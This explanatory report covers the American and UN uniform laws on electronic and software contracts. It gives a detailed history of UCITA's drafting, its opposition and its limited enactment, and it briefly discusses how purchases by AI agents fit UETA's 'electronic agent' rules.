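# Lessons from contested uniform software-transaction laws for drafting AI agent rules

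## What are uniform laws, and how can a program make a contract?

A uniform law is a statute that several jurisdictions enact in the same or nearly the same words, so that a contract has the same effect on both sides of a border. Uniform laws are especially useful in the United States because contract law there is mostly state law, and a company that sells nationwide would otherwise face fifty sets of rules. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods, bank payments and secured loans. Every state has enacted all or part of it.

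Around 2000, drafters in the United States and at the United Nations began to address contracts made by computer programs. Two American uniform acts came out in 1999. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a long code for contracts over software and digital information, and only two states enacted it. The narrower Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) aimed to give electronic records, signatures and contracts the same legal force as paper ones, and nearly every state enacted it. The UN adopted the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts in 2005 and the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024.

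### How a uniform act comes into being

Most American uniform acts come from the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), which in 1999 was still called the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL). It dates from 1892 and has more than 300 members, all lawyers, judges or law professors. In most states the governor appoints them. The ULC says that its members are unpaid and that state appropriations cover most of its costs. Its texts become law only if legislatures pass them.

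Anyone may propose a subject, including a private company or a single citizen. If the proposal looks promising, a study committee of commissioners considers whether the states need a uniform law on it and who would support one. The ULC's executive committee then decides whether to appoint a drafting committee. In *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), the ULC announced new committees on subjects including forged property deeds, pet custody after divorce, and shops that refuse cash.

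A drafting committee of the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has a chair, several commissioners and a reporter, usually a law professor, who writes the text. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, sends at least one adviser. Trade associations, companies and consumer groups may also send representatives, called observers. According to the ULC's *Types of Committees*, the meetings are open to the public and anyone present may join the discussion. A committee typically meets three times a year for at least two years, counting the session at which the full ULC reads its draft line by line. An organisation that can pay a lawyer to attend every session over several years will probably have more influence on the wording than one that can only send a single letter.

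The full ULC must go through each draft section by section at two or more annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote. An act passes if a majority of the states present, and at least twenty states, approve it. With all fifty states present, 26 votes would be enough, so the ULC can approve an act that nearly half the states oppose.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) went through these steps in about three years. Conference committees looked at electronic commerce at the annual meeting in August 1996, and the commissioners approved the act in Denver in July 1999. Patricia Brumfield Fry, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, chaired a committee of seven drawn from law schools, private practice and state legal offices. Three American Bar Association advisers worked with the committee.

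After the vote the act goes to the state legislatures, which may pass it whole, amend it or ignore it. The Wisconsin Legislature (2021) describes uniform acts as templates for consideration. Section 3 of UETA has a bracketed space where a state can list laws it wants to exempt from the act, although the drafters advised against adding any. Each such change makes the law less uniform across states. The ULC calls an act a "model act" when it can achieve most of its purpose even if some states alter it or pass only part of it.

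### UN conventions and model laws

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) does comparable work between countries. The General Assembly set it up in 1966 to harmonise trade law, and it produces conventions and model laws.

A convention is a treaty that binds the states that choose to join it. Those states may depart from its wording only where it allows reservations. UNCITRAL explains that a state that has signed must take a further step, such as ratification, to become a party, and may also need to pass domestic legislation before the treaty's terms apply there. A model law is a template that national legislatures can copy, adapt or ignore. States do not sign it, so they can change its clauses without breaching an obligation.

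Model laws spread more easily than treaties but become less uniform as jurisdictions adopt them. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has reached more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In Canada, every province and territory except Quebec adopted a uniform act based on it. UETA's drafters list the same UN text as a source for their sections on electronic contracts and automated transactions, which explains much of the similar wording in the American and UN rules.

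### The working parts of a contract

A contract begins with an offer, a proposal definite enough that the other party can accept it by saying "yes." In one example from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, A emails B an offer to buy 100 widgets for $1,000, with delivery next Tuesday, and B emails back to accept. The law treats these emails as it would treat letters. In a second example, A leaves out the number of widgets. That agreement is unenforceable, as it would be on paper, because the Uniform Commercial Code requires a written quantity for a sale of that size.

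Assent is the agreement that offer and acceptance express. American courts judge it by a person's words and conduct, not her unexpressed thoughts. Online, the usual sign of assent is a click. Under UETA, a person can form a contract with a website by taking an action she is free to refuse and knows, or has reason to know, will complete the deal. For example, a visitor who sees a notice limiting a site's information to personal use and clicks "agree" to enter has accepted that limit. A visitor who enters an open site without agreeing to anything has not formed a contract.

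Attribution means treating an order as a particular person's or company's act. UETA attributes an order to a company whether the owner typed it, an employee with permission typed it, or the company's computer was set to order stock when supplies ran low. It does not attribute a forged order, or one that a hacker sent, to the company. Passwords and similar security checks can be evidence of whether an order was the company's act. Even an order attributed to the company can have no effect because of fraud or mistake.

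The law of mistake applies when what a party communicates differs from what it meant. Suppose a buyer wants 100 widgets. If he types 1,000 by accident, UETA's drafters call that an error. If he types 100 and his computer system turns it into 1,000 when sending the order, they call it a change. Either way, the order is for 900 more widgets than he wanted, and the law has to determine who bears the cost.

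### Default rules and mandatory rules

Much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply unless the contract provides otherwise, while mandatory rules apply regardless of the contract. Most of UETA's rules are defaults. For example, an email counts as received once it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody opens it, but the parties may agree on a different test. A few protections are mandatory. A person who has dealt electronically once can still refuse to do so next time. A person can also, under certain conditions, undo a mistake made while dealing with a seller's program that gave no chance to correct it. The drafters reasoned that a seller can avoid this problem by adding a confirmation screen, so it should not be able to avoid the rule through a contract clause.

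The choice between the two kinds of rule can matter more than it seems to. Suppose an online shop sells a $200 printer, and its order form has a pre-ticked box for a $60 service plan. A buyer misses the box, presses "buy" and pays $260. If the law counts an untouched ticked box as assent, the shop keeps the $60. If the law requires the buyer to tick the box herself, she gets it back. The choice of rule affects only buyers who don't read the form carefully. If the shop takes 10,000 orders and a tenth of the buyers overlook the box, the legislature's choice determines whether the shop or those buyers keep $60,000.

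Suppose next that the legislature sides with the buyer, but only through a default rule. The shop can then add a sentence to its terms of sale saying that a ticked box counts as agreement, whoever ticked it. Most buyers will accept those terms without reading them and lose the protection. A mandatory rule would apply despite the added sentence. When businesses write the terms and customers click through them, a default rule that favours the customer may give little protection, and one that favours the business will almost never change.

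### When no person is watching

Contract rules about offers and mistakes assume a person on each side. An offer is someone's proposal, and a mistake requires someone who meant something else. In the guide to its 2024 Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes contracts as formed by "expressions of will" exchanged between the parties.

UETA's comments give the example of a car maker's computer that receives information about the company's stock and, within limits set in advance, sends an order to a supplier's computer. The supplier's computer confirms the order and starts the shipment. Both companies may run this way for months without any employee seeing an individual order. If prices then jump and the supplier wants to get out of a sale, it can argue that nobody at the company ever agreed to it.

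A legislature could accept the argument and decide that no contract exists, but that would have disrupted a method of ordering that large companies already relied on in the 1990s. It could instead treat the program as a legal person with a will of its own, an idea that law professors were debating by 1992. The drafters of UETA chose a third option, which was to find the intention in whoever put the program to work. They wrote that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine."

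That answer is easy to accept for the car maker, since anyone can trace the order to a limit that an employee typed in. It is harder to accept when the program's output can't be predicted from its instructions. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) describes automation as creating a "disconnect" between the parties and their contractual actions, which grows as systems become more complex. With artificial intelligence, it may be difficult to explain what a system did or to trace the result to what a particular party wanted.

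### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" has caused trouble in this field for 25 years because it has three meanings with very different legal consequences.

A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. The standard American statement of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a private law-reform body that also co-sponsors the UCC. The principal must consent to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must consent to act on those terms. The agent then owes her loyalty and reasonable care, and must stay within the authority she has given.

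An agent's authority includes what a reasonable agent would infer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant whose boss hands him an urgent document at 3 p.m. and tells him to get it to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think he likely had the authority, given the urgency and the lack of other instructions, and if he paid out of his own pocket, the boss must reimburse him. An agent who exceeds his authority may become personally liable on the deal, lose his pay or owe damages.

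An electronic agent, the term in UCITA and UETA, is a program that acts in a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Simple programs qualify, such as the order page of an online bookshop or the car maker's reordering system. UETA's drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. The program itself does not consent, owes no duties and has no money to pay for its errors.

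An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user with little supervision. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts agents with the language models underneath them, which produce text on request. An agent can take an open-ended goal, make a plan and carry it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other tools. Desai and Riedl point out that a conventional program has a finite set of possible responses, however large, while a system that runs on a language model has no obvious limit to the actions it may generate.

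An AI agent that buys things will usually fit UETA's broad definition of an electronic agent. But it is not a legal agent, because the *Restatement* reserves that role for persons and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So when the software buys the wrong thing, nobody can sue the software, and the loss has to fall on the user, the seller or the company that supplied it. UNCITRAL's Model Law avoids the word "agent" and refers to "automated systems" instead. Its drafters also avoided "autonomous", so as not to suggest that a machine has a will of its own.

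These systems are now in commercial use. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser, and Kolt lists negotiating health insurance as a prospective use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that OpenAI has since put a checkout inside its chatbot and that Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature places orders with other merchants. It also reports that 49 states have adopted UETA, which makes the 1999 act the main American law on these purchases for now. Legislatures have begun to write newer rules. The proposed AI AGENT Act in the United States, for example, deals with software that a user authorises to act on a large online platform.

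## How was UCITA written, and why did only two states enact it?

UCITA began as a proposed chapter of the Uniform Commercial Code. Article 2 of the Code, written mostly in the 1950s, covers sales of goods, and courts had been stretching it to apply to software. It fit software poorly because customers can copy a program for almost nothing and publishers usually license programs instead of selling them. In about 1991, a subcommittee of the American Bar Association (ABA) concluded that software licences needed clearer law, according to *UCITA*, a master's thesis on the act (Rowe, 2001). The same year, a study committee of the Code's two sponsors, the ULC and the American Law Institute (ALI), proposed revising Article 2 to settle the status of software.

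### A separate article for software

Raymond Nimmer, a law professor who advised the project on technology, first suggested a single article with a "hub" of general contract rules and separate "spokes" for goods and for licences. *Examining the Impact of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (Kinstlick, 2000) gives the fullest account of what followed. Kinstlick worked for Prudential Insurance and wrote as a corporate software customer. She reports that publishers of mass-market software liked Nimmer's plan, while firms that built custom programs or sold hardware had earlier argued against any uniform law. By the mid-1990s the mass-market publishers dominated the industry.

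In 1995 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that included Microsoft, proposed a separate article for software contracts. The ULC's executive committee adopted the proposal over the recommendation of its own Article 2 drafting committee. Nimmer defended the choice, arguing that licences raise commercial questions that a law on the sale of goods cannot resolve. Stephen Chow, a commissioner from Massachusetts who sat on the software committee, doubted that a separate article was needed, pointing to scores of court decisions that had applied Article 2 to programs without visible harm to the industry.

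The new text was Article 2B, and Nimmer was its reporter. The archive for the Uniform Law Commission's *Computer Information Transactions Act* holds six drafts from 1997 alone, and Rowe counts sixteen public meetings over four years. The Independent Computer Consultants Association, which represents individual developers and small software firms, sent someone to several of the meetings and proposed changes. The committee adopted none of them, and the association later opposed the act.

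David Rice, one of the ALI's members on the drafting committee, described the main worry in a December 1997 letter. He wrote that most of the draft's default rules were what a publisher would have put in its standard form anyway, which left customers with no leverage to bargain for different terms.

### The American Law Institute withdraws

Any addition to the Code needed the approval of both sponsors. At the ALI's annual meeting in May 1998, members passed a motion that Article 2B "should be returned to the Drafting Committee for fundamental revision." Kaner (2000) wrote in *Why You Should Oppose UCITA* that the revisions never came. Kaner, a lawyer and software consultant, had attended the drafting meetings on the customers' side since early 1996.

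On 7 April 1999 the two sponsors announced jointly that the draft would stay out of the Code and that the ULC would issue it as a separate act. The ALI's Council still had "significant reservations" about some key provisions and about the draft's clarity and coherence. According to Braucher (2000), *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)*, a paper submitted to the Federal Trade Commission, the sponsors had never before split over a Code project in the Code's fifty years. Braucher, who taught contract law at the University of Arizona and belonged to the ALI, opposed the act. The ALI could keep the text out of the Code, she explains, but its director told members in May 1999 that the ULC had a legal right to continue alone.

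Three ALI members of the old committee, including Rice, declined to advise the new one. In a memorandum of 7 May 1999, they agreed that software contracts needed clearer law. But they thought the ULC mainly wanted to get the draft approved quickly, and that the draft was not flexible enough for a fast-changing technology.

Supporters described the split more mildly. The New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (1999) record a speaker named Evenchick saying that the ALI did not oppose the act and only felt that it needed more work. He had also heard that the federal government would step in if the ULC waited too long. That fear probably explains some of the haste, since Congress was considering several bills that would have overridden parts of state contract law.

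The ULC renamed the draft UCITA and took it up in July 1999, at the annual meeting that also approved UETA. The debate ran for several days, and a motion to shelve the project drew a dozen votes, which Kinstlick calls unprecedented. Braucher reports that the ULC's president conceded that the act had flaws and asked the commissioners to let the legislatures give it a "field test." On 29 July the states approved it 43 to 6, with two abstentions. Alaska, Iowa, Minnesota, Nebraska, North Carolina and Utah voted no. The margin poorly predicted what legislatures would do, and two of the six dissenting states later passed laws against the act.

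### The opponents and their reasons

In the week before the vote, 24 state attorneys general wrote to the ULC opposing UCITA. One complaint was that a publisher could change the terms of a licence after the customer had accepted it, and the customer's only remedy would be to cancel. They predicted that dishonest sellers would take advantage. Warren, in a column for state and local officials, quotes their conclusion that the act was "an open invitation to those persons to exploit our citizens."

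In a letter, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, objected mainly to the timing of disclosure. Under UCITA, a customer might not see a program's restrictions until after paying for it and opening the box. The staff thought sellers should disclose important terms before the sale, as they must for goods. They had raised the same concerns in October 1998 and said the drafters had since significantly addressed only one of them. The letter did not commit the agency, although the FTC records that its commissioners voted 4–0 to let the staff send it.

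Libraries feared that UCITA would limit their ability to lend. Copyright law lets them lend the copies they buy, but a licence can forbid a customer to pass a copy on. Rowe, writing from the libraries' point of view, argued that the act's definitions would cover nearly everything a library acquires in digital form. Five national library associations wrote in opposition, and the American Library Association helped found the coalition that fought the act in the states.

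The two main professional societies in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also opposed the act. The ACM warned in a press release that the act could discourage reliable software and limit what customers could do about faulty programs (forwarded to a mailing list by Farber, 1999, *A press release on ACM's UCITA letter*). Kaner cited this opposition to argue that software publishers supported the act but the software industry as a whole did not.

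Large companies that bought software were perhaps the most damaging opponents, because they had lobbyists in every state capital. Caterpillar, Boeing, John Deere, Johnson & Johnson and Walgreens all raised concerns. Their lawyers expected to have to read the licence for every program that any employee installed. Kaner gives the example of a free photo-album program on Intel's website in March 2000. Its licence included a clause, more than 500 words in, that gave Intel ownership of works that made use of the program. An employee building a company's website could have accepted it with a click. The lawyers thought courts would probably not enforce such a term under existing law but might under UCITA. Business customers also feared a clause that let a publisher disable a program remotely in some disputes. Insurers estimated early on that UCITA would cost them tens of millions of dollars a year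 if many states enacted it.

Big businesses don't usually fight commercial codes, and Razook's *The Politics and Promise of UCITA* has a good explanation of why some fought this one. A company that buys steel usually sells something too, so it can accept a disclaimer of warranties that it also writes into its own contracts. Software firms are nearly always the ones granting licences and Caterpillar is nearly always a customer, so Caterpillar had no reason to accept a rule that favoured publishers.

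The film, broadcasting, newspaper and magazine industries had a narrower grievance: they objected to being covered by the act at all. The drafters had written it for "computer information" in general, which could include a digital film or an online newspaper. In *UCC 2B/UCITA Resurrected*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that covering content as well as software was logical but a mistake, and that it quickly made the project more enemies.

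### The supporters and their answer

UCITA's main supporters were software publishers and other technology companies. According to Rowe, the members of their lobby, the Digital Commerce Coalition, in 2001 included Microsoft, Adobe, Intel, Dell, Novell, Symantec, the publisher Reed Elsevier and the National Association of Securities Dealers.

Carlyle Ring, who chaired the drafting committee, defended the act in *An Overview of the Virginia UCITA* (2001). He argues that critics should have compared it with existing law rather than with an ideal law. Courts had been enforcing licences sealed inside software boxes since 1993, he says, and UCITA put limits on those licences. As he reads the older law, a publisher could shut down a program remotely as long as nobody trespassed or breached the peace, whereas UCITA required the customer's separate consent. He adds that UCITA gave software buyers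 implied warranties, which the common law did not. He thought the remaining critics wanted the government to write contract terms, and that mandatory rules would hold back products nobody had yet imagined.

Some of the drafters were blunter. The official notes to the July 1998 draft say of the many public statements about its effect on consumers, "Most are political efforts to mislead." Nimmer wrote in December 1999 of "fabricated or uninformed claims of opposition."

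The drafters were right that UCITA did not expressly override any consumer protection statute, as the FTC staff said. But Braucher objected that many of those statutes apply to "sales" of goods and services, while UCITA classed software contracts as licences. A publisher could therefore argue that the statutes no longer applied, and a customer might have to go to court to find out. Both states that enacted UCITA later amended their consumer protection laws to state that they covered these contracts. Ring calls Virginia's change a clarification, but legislators probably would not have made it if the uniform text had already been clear.

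Kinstlick's comparison on remote shutdown is weaker. He cites a law review comment that, as of autumn 1999, had found only one case in which a court tolerated the practice and several in which courts had awarded damages against the software supplier. If existing law already discouraged remote shutdown, a statute allowing it under certain conditions could help publishers.

### Virginia, Maryland and the exclusions

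Virginia moved first, beginning its study of the act in September 1999, weeks after the ULC's vote. The panel that advised its legislature included the chair of UCITA's drafting committee. The bill passed the House of Delegates 92 to 5 and the Senate 39 to 0. Governor Jim Gilmore said he expected a sound legal framework to draw entrepreneurs to the state. Maryland wanted to attract the same companies, and its House leadership made UCITA a leadership bill. The bill met more opposition there, passing the House 96 to 39 and the Senate 37 to 8 over the objections of retailers, librarians, consumer groups, Bell Atlantic and several manufacturers. Maryland was the first state where the law applied, because its act took effect on 1 October 2000, while Virginia had delayed its own until July 2001 to leave time for amendments.

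The economic argument was flawed because UCITA let a publisher choose which state's law would govern a licence. A company in California could use Maryland's act without moving anybody there. Braucher adds that specialists in corporate location say an educated workforce matters far more to technology firms than a contract statute does.

In Virginia, film companies, newspaper and magazine publishers, record companies and telephone companies negotiated exclusions from the bill. In Maryland, insurers obtained a partial one. Maryland's attorney general, who had signed the letter against UCITA, asked the legislature to exclude consumer contracts too. He failed but won some modest changes, the most important of which extended the state's consumer protection act to UCITA contracts. His request was much harder to grant than a film studio's because consumer contracts would be the largest group of transactions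 under the act, and excluding them would have removed much of what software publishers wanted.

The ULC then revised the uniform text at its annual meeting in summer 2000. Braucher's account shows that the state bargains carried over unevenly.

| Group | In the state acts, 2000 | In the uniform text, August 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Film, press, music and telephone companies | Exclusions | The same exclusions |
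| Insurers | Partial exclusion in Maryland | A different partial exclusion, which insurers liked less |
| Consumers | No exclusion; Maryland extended its consumer protection act | No exclusion and none of Maryland's consumer amendments; a ban on remote shutdown as a remedy in mass-market licences |

The ban on remote shutdown was a real gain for consumers, though Braucher thought publishers might avoid it by using another section, on electronic limits to use. Otherwise, a state that took up the revised text got a version that already contained the film studios' exclusion, while its consumer advocates had to start again. The exclusions may have changed some minds. Warner Bros. was one of the studios that objected in 2000, and by late 2001 its parent, AOL Time Warner, belonged to the Digital Commerce Coalition. The merger with AOL, an online service with its own licences, could explain that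 membership just as well.

Virginia's legislature used its extra year to revise the act, passing amendments in early 2001 without a vote against them. The amendments stated that every consumer protection law overrides the act, tightened the limits on remote shutdown, and gave non-profit libraries a default right to lend copies that come on a disc. A licence could still remove the lending right if the term was conspicuous and the library specifically agreed to it. The Virginia Library Association dropped its opposition, with reservations.

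UCITA bills stalled in other states. In Illinois, the sponsor held his bill back after hearing from Caterpillar and John Deere. Oklahoma's sponsor agreed not to proceed until the two sides reached a consensus, which they never did. Delaware tabled its bill, Hawaii's bill died, and legislative leaders in Maine blocked one. Rowe counts twelve jurisdictions where UCITA came up in 2000 or 2001 and was not enacted. Soon after the first two enactments, the law firm Wiggin and Dana had reported a general expectation that most states would adopt the act within five years.

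### Bomb-shelter laws

UCITA could apply to businesses in states that declined to enact it. Suppose a hospital in Iowa licenses billing software, and the licence says that Maryland law governs. Under UCITA, which Maryland enacted, that clause is valid even if neither party has any connection with Maryland, so the act could apply to the hospital without the approval of Iowa's legislature. McDonald (2000), in *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA*, warned company lawyers that the act could apply even without such a clause if the software company was located in a UCITA state.

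Iowa responded with the first bomb-shelter law, which the governor approved on 15 May 2000 as part of the bill that enacted UETA, another uniform act. If a software licence chooses the law of a UCITA state, an Iowa resident or a company based in Iowa can set that choice aside, and Iowa law then governs. This protection would be weaker if the licence also required the parties to sue in Maryland, since a Maryland court would decide for itself how much weight to give Iowa's statute.

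The Iowa Legislature originally set the state's law to expire on 1 July 2001 and declared that it intended to consider UCITA that year. It then postponed the expiry, first to 2002 with *House File 569* and then by another year. *House File 456* (2003) removed the expiry date and the statement about considering UCITA.

North Carolina and West Virginia passed bomb-shelter laws in 2001, and Vermont did so in 2003, effective 1 January 2004. All four laws use nearly identical wording. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Choice of law in computer information agreement* (2001) and the Vermont General Assembly's *Choice of law in computer information agreement* (2003) also bar the parties from contracting out of the protection and end it if the state enacts UCITA.

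Insurers backed the Vermont bill, which shows that their partial exclusion from UCITA had done little to satisfy them. A spokesman for the Alliance, an insurers' trade group, told Claims Journal (2003) that UCITA gave software companies too much power in negotiating licences.

### The end of the campaign

The ABA usually reviews and approves the ULC's uniform acts, which helps them in the legislatures, but it never approved UCITA. In 2001 the ABA's Tort and Insurance Practice Section drafted a resolution asking the ABA to oppose the act and calling on the ULC to withdraw and rewrite it. The ABA set the resolution aside and appointed a task force to work with the ULC, which agreed to stop lobbying until the two met that November.

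At the ULC's annual meeting in Tucson in the summer of 2002, its president, K. King Burnett, admitted that few states were enacting UCITA and that ABA approval would be hard to win. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that he gave the act another year before the ULC would have to consider a different approach. Commissioners circulated a petition to turn UCITA into a model act, which would have ended the need for ABA approval and the push for uniform enactment, but they later withdrew the petition. The ULC also amended the act again at the meeting, mainly, in Razook's account, to win over large commercial customers.

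Razook thought the amended act was an acceptable middle ground, but the commercial customers disagreed. In January 2003 the Society for Information Management (2003), whose members ran computing at more than 2,200 large companies, wrote to the ABA's delegates that UCITA remained unfairly biased toward technology vendors and urged them to vote it down.

The ULC withdrew its resolution before the delegates could vote at the ABA's February 2003 meeting in Seattle, so the ABA neither endorsed nor formally rejected the act. AFFECT, the coalition of opponents, took the withdrawal as an admission that the resolution would have lost, according to a press release that a reader posted under Slashdot's *ABA Withdraws Consideration of UCITA* (2003). This is an opponent's interpretation, but it is hard to see why else the ULC would have given up its best chance of an endorsement. Bills in Oklahoma and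 Nevada failed the same year. Insurance Journal's *UCITA Legislation Dies in Okla; NCCUSL Withdraws Resolution Before ABA* (2003) quotes an insurers' representative who hoped other states would follow Oklahoma.

At its annual meeting that summer, the ULC stopped spending money to promote UCITA and dismissed the committee that had been standing by to revise it. Law Journal Newsletters' *Developments of Note* (2003) dates the decision to 31 July and gives the ULC's reasons as a lack of acceptance and widespread political opposition. The ULC did not repeal UCITA or downgrade it to a model act, and any legislature could still have enacted it.

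Okerson (2003), in *ALA News Re. NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release*, forwarded to a library mailing list an American Library Association newsletter containing Burnett's letter to the commissioners. Burnett praised the drafters and blamed "intense and incessant politics" by consumer groups, insurers, libraries and their allies, who he said had offered no concrete alternative. Braucher replied in the same newsletter that the problems were about policy. Burnett's complaint is only partly fair. Kaner, Rice and the consultants' association had all made specific criticisms of the drafts, and the FTC staff had recommended changes in 1998. But the coalition did form to stop UCITA, and it had no bill of its own.

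### UCITA today

UCITA is still in force in both states. The July 2026 edition of the Code of Virginia includes it as the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), although the legislature has repealed and replaced several sections. One replacement is headed "Consumer protection law governs." Maryland's version is Title 22 of the state's commercial law, which appears in Justia's *Maryland Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2023) and in a later copy at CounselStack. The four bomb-shelter laws are also still in force, and Iowa's is now in a separate section outside UETA.

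Goldman once thought Virginia and Maryland would eventually repeal their acts, since nobody had a stake in keeping them. Neither state has done so, but he was probably right that nobody had a stake. He reports that when he negotiated contracts with companies in those two states, the parties always agreed that UCITA would not apply.

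## What did UCITA's contract terms give vendors and users?

Most of the fight over UCITA concerned the standard licence that comes with a program. The Code of Virginia numbers the act from section 59.1-501.1, so uniform section 209 is section 59.1-502.9 there, or 502.9 for short. Virginia's text includes amendments from 2001 and 2004, several of which address critics' complaints about the 1999 and 2000 versions.

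### Terms that arrive after payment

Suppose a woman pays $80 for a boxed program and first sees the licence on the installation screen. Under section 502.9, in the Code of Virginia's *Formation and Terms* (2000), the licence binds her if she has had an opportunity to review the terms and agrees to them before or during her first use. Section 501.13:1, in the Code's *General Provisions* (2000), allows that review to come after payment as long as she can return the program if she refuses the terms.

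If she refuses, she gets back the $80 and her postage. If she had to install the program to read the licence, and installing it altered her computer, she can also recover the reasonable cost of undoing the change. The publisher cannot use the licence to remove these rights.

Braucher called this right of return close to meaningless. It ends when the customer clicks "I agree", and software companies knew that people who had already paid rarely used it. She also worried about competition, because a buyer who sees only one product's terms, and only after paying, cannot compare them with a rival's, and journalists will have trouble publishing comparisons.

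Some business customers do not even get the refund. Kaner describes a promotion by CompuServe, an internet provider, that gave $400 towards a new computer to customers who signed up for three years at $21.95 a month, or about $790 in total. He could not find the terms of service on the company's website or get them by email. When he began installing the software, it asked for his credit card number before displaying any terms. He argued that a customer who disliked the terms would have no right to cancel. Under Virginia's text, that is probably true of a small firm, but consumers would keep the refund because the text treats every consumer contract as a mass-market transaction.

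Under section 501.14:1, publishers selling online can meet the review requirement in advance. A publisher can display the terms, or say where to find them, near the product's description and before the customer has to pay. Or it can announce that terms are available and send them promptly on request. Either way, it must not stop the customer from printing or saving them. A publisher that does this owes no refund to a customer who later objects to the terms, which gives it some reason to disclose early.

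But the method is optional, and a publisher may still withhold its terms until after payment. Braucher pointed out that the payment page could give the address of another website without a link, or even a postal address. She reports that the ULC's representatives vigorously opposed proposals to require online disclosure before payment. Overall, the late-terms rules favoured publishers, who could choose when customers saw the terms and in return had to offer a refund that few would claim.

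### A click as agreement

Under section 501.12, a customer who has had an opportunity to review the terms agrees to them by signing, or by intentionally doing something she has reason to know the other side will take as agreement. Clicking "I agree" is enough. Section 502.8 then makes every term in the document part of the contract, even those she didn't know about or understand. A first contract can also set what counts as agreement to later ones. Braucher gives the example of a licence under which merely using a future product counts as agreeing to its terms.

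Intel's free photo-album program is a good test of these rules. Its licence claimed ownership of users' work, including patents, copyrights and trade secrets, and the next clause obliged users to disclose information to Intel. Kaner imagines a technician who uses the program on his company's public website and in a password-protected presentation of new product ideas, both of which Intel would partly own if the ownership clause is enforceable.

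The right of return does not help the company because the program was free. Its lawyer could argue that the clause is unconscionable, or so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce it, but courts rarely accept that argument from a business. She could also argue under section 501.5 that the clause violates a fundamental public policy. Kaner was not sure which policy she would cite, and the court would still have to find that the policy clearly outweighed the interest in enforcing the contract.

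Section 2B-308 of an early draft, from December 1996, would have given her a better argument. It excluded any term that the publisher should know would lead an ordinary, reasonable customer to refuse the licence if she knew it was there. Intel's web page used a travel company as a sample customer, and Intel could hardly have argued that a travel company would knowingly give up rights in its website in exchange for some picture effects. Kaner thought even this protection weak, but the drafters dropped it and UCITA has no equivalent. The test covered only terms that a customer would refuse, and most customers accept ordinary terms, such as limits on damages, every day, though publishers could fairly have objected that customers would use the clause to challenge those terms too.

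UCITA gave customers some protection against bad terms. In a mass-market licence, section 502.9 excludes a term that is unconscionable, that conflicts with the parties' express agreement, or that the customer cannot view both before and after agreeing. A publisher cannot contract out of the rule on unconscionability. Virginia's section 501.11 also covers unconscionable conduct in getting a customer to sign or in collecting a debt. Braucher had criticised the uniform text for not covering such conduct in getting a customer to sign.

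Customers' freedom to criticise products took longer to secure. In July 1999 the licence for VirusScan, McAfee's antivirus program, barred customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent. Nimmer called it a myth that UCITA let publishers silence their customers, and no section explicitly did so. Kaner replied that the act made any use outside a licence's express limits a breach, and defined those limits to include limits on disclosure. Virginia's section 501.5 now prevents the publisher of a generally available program from enforcing a term that bars end users from lawful public discussion of it.

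### A licence in place of a sale

If a customer buys Microsoft Word and a book about Word from the same cashier, the book is sold, but under UCITA the program is only licensed. Section 501.2 defines a licence as a contract that permits the use of information but limits that use, even if the customer owns the disc. Braucher says that before UCITA most courts had treated mass-market software transactions as sales of goods.

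The label matters because many consumer laws refer to sales or goods. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, for example, stops a seller who gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming implied warranties. The software publishers' own trade association said in a 1993 guide that it was reasonable to assume the act covered programs for home computers. Kaner cites a Texas case over MS-DOS 6.0, a Microsoft operating system whose compression problems caused about three users in 1,000 to lose some data. Microsoft had disclaimed the implied warranties, but the court still applied one, apparently because of the federal act.

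Kaner argued that UCITA would take software outside the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act. He probably overstated the danger, since a state legislature cannot narrow a federal statute. State warranty laws were more exposed. Virginia removed most of that risk in 2004 with section 501.4:1, which keeps consumer protection laws applicable to the same transactions they would cover if UCITA did not exist. Any standards those laws set for consent, or for how prominent a term must be, also apply.

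Licences could also stop users from reselling software or giving it away. Under copyright law's first sale doctrine, the owner of a lawful copy may do either. In 1908 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a notice in a book that forbade resale below a minimum price. But section 505.3, in the Code of Virginia's *Transfer of Interests and Rights* (2000), makes a ban on transfer enforceable in a software licence. Kaner's examples include a man who cannot lawfully give his sister a game he has tired of, even if he keeps no copy, and a company that sells its business and has to ask every publisher for permission to pass on its software.

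Virginia's version is somewhat less strict. In a mass-market licence, a ban on transfer must be conspicuous, and it cannot stop a customer from giving a program away with a computer to a public school, a public library, a charity or another consumer. The man may give his sister his old computer with the game on it, but not the game alone. The exception does not cover sales, so it does not help second-hand shops. Publishers benefit most from the ban because used copies compete with new ones.

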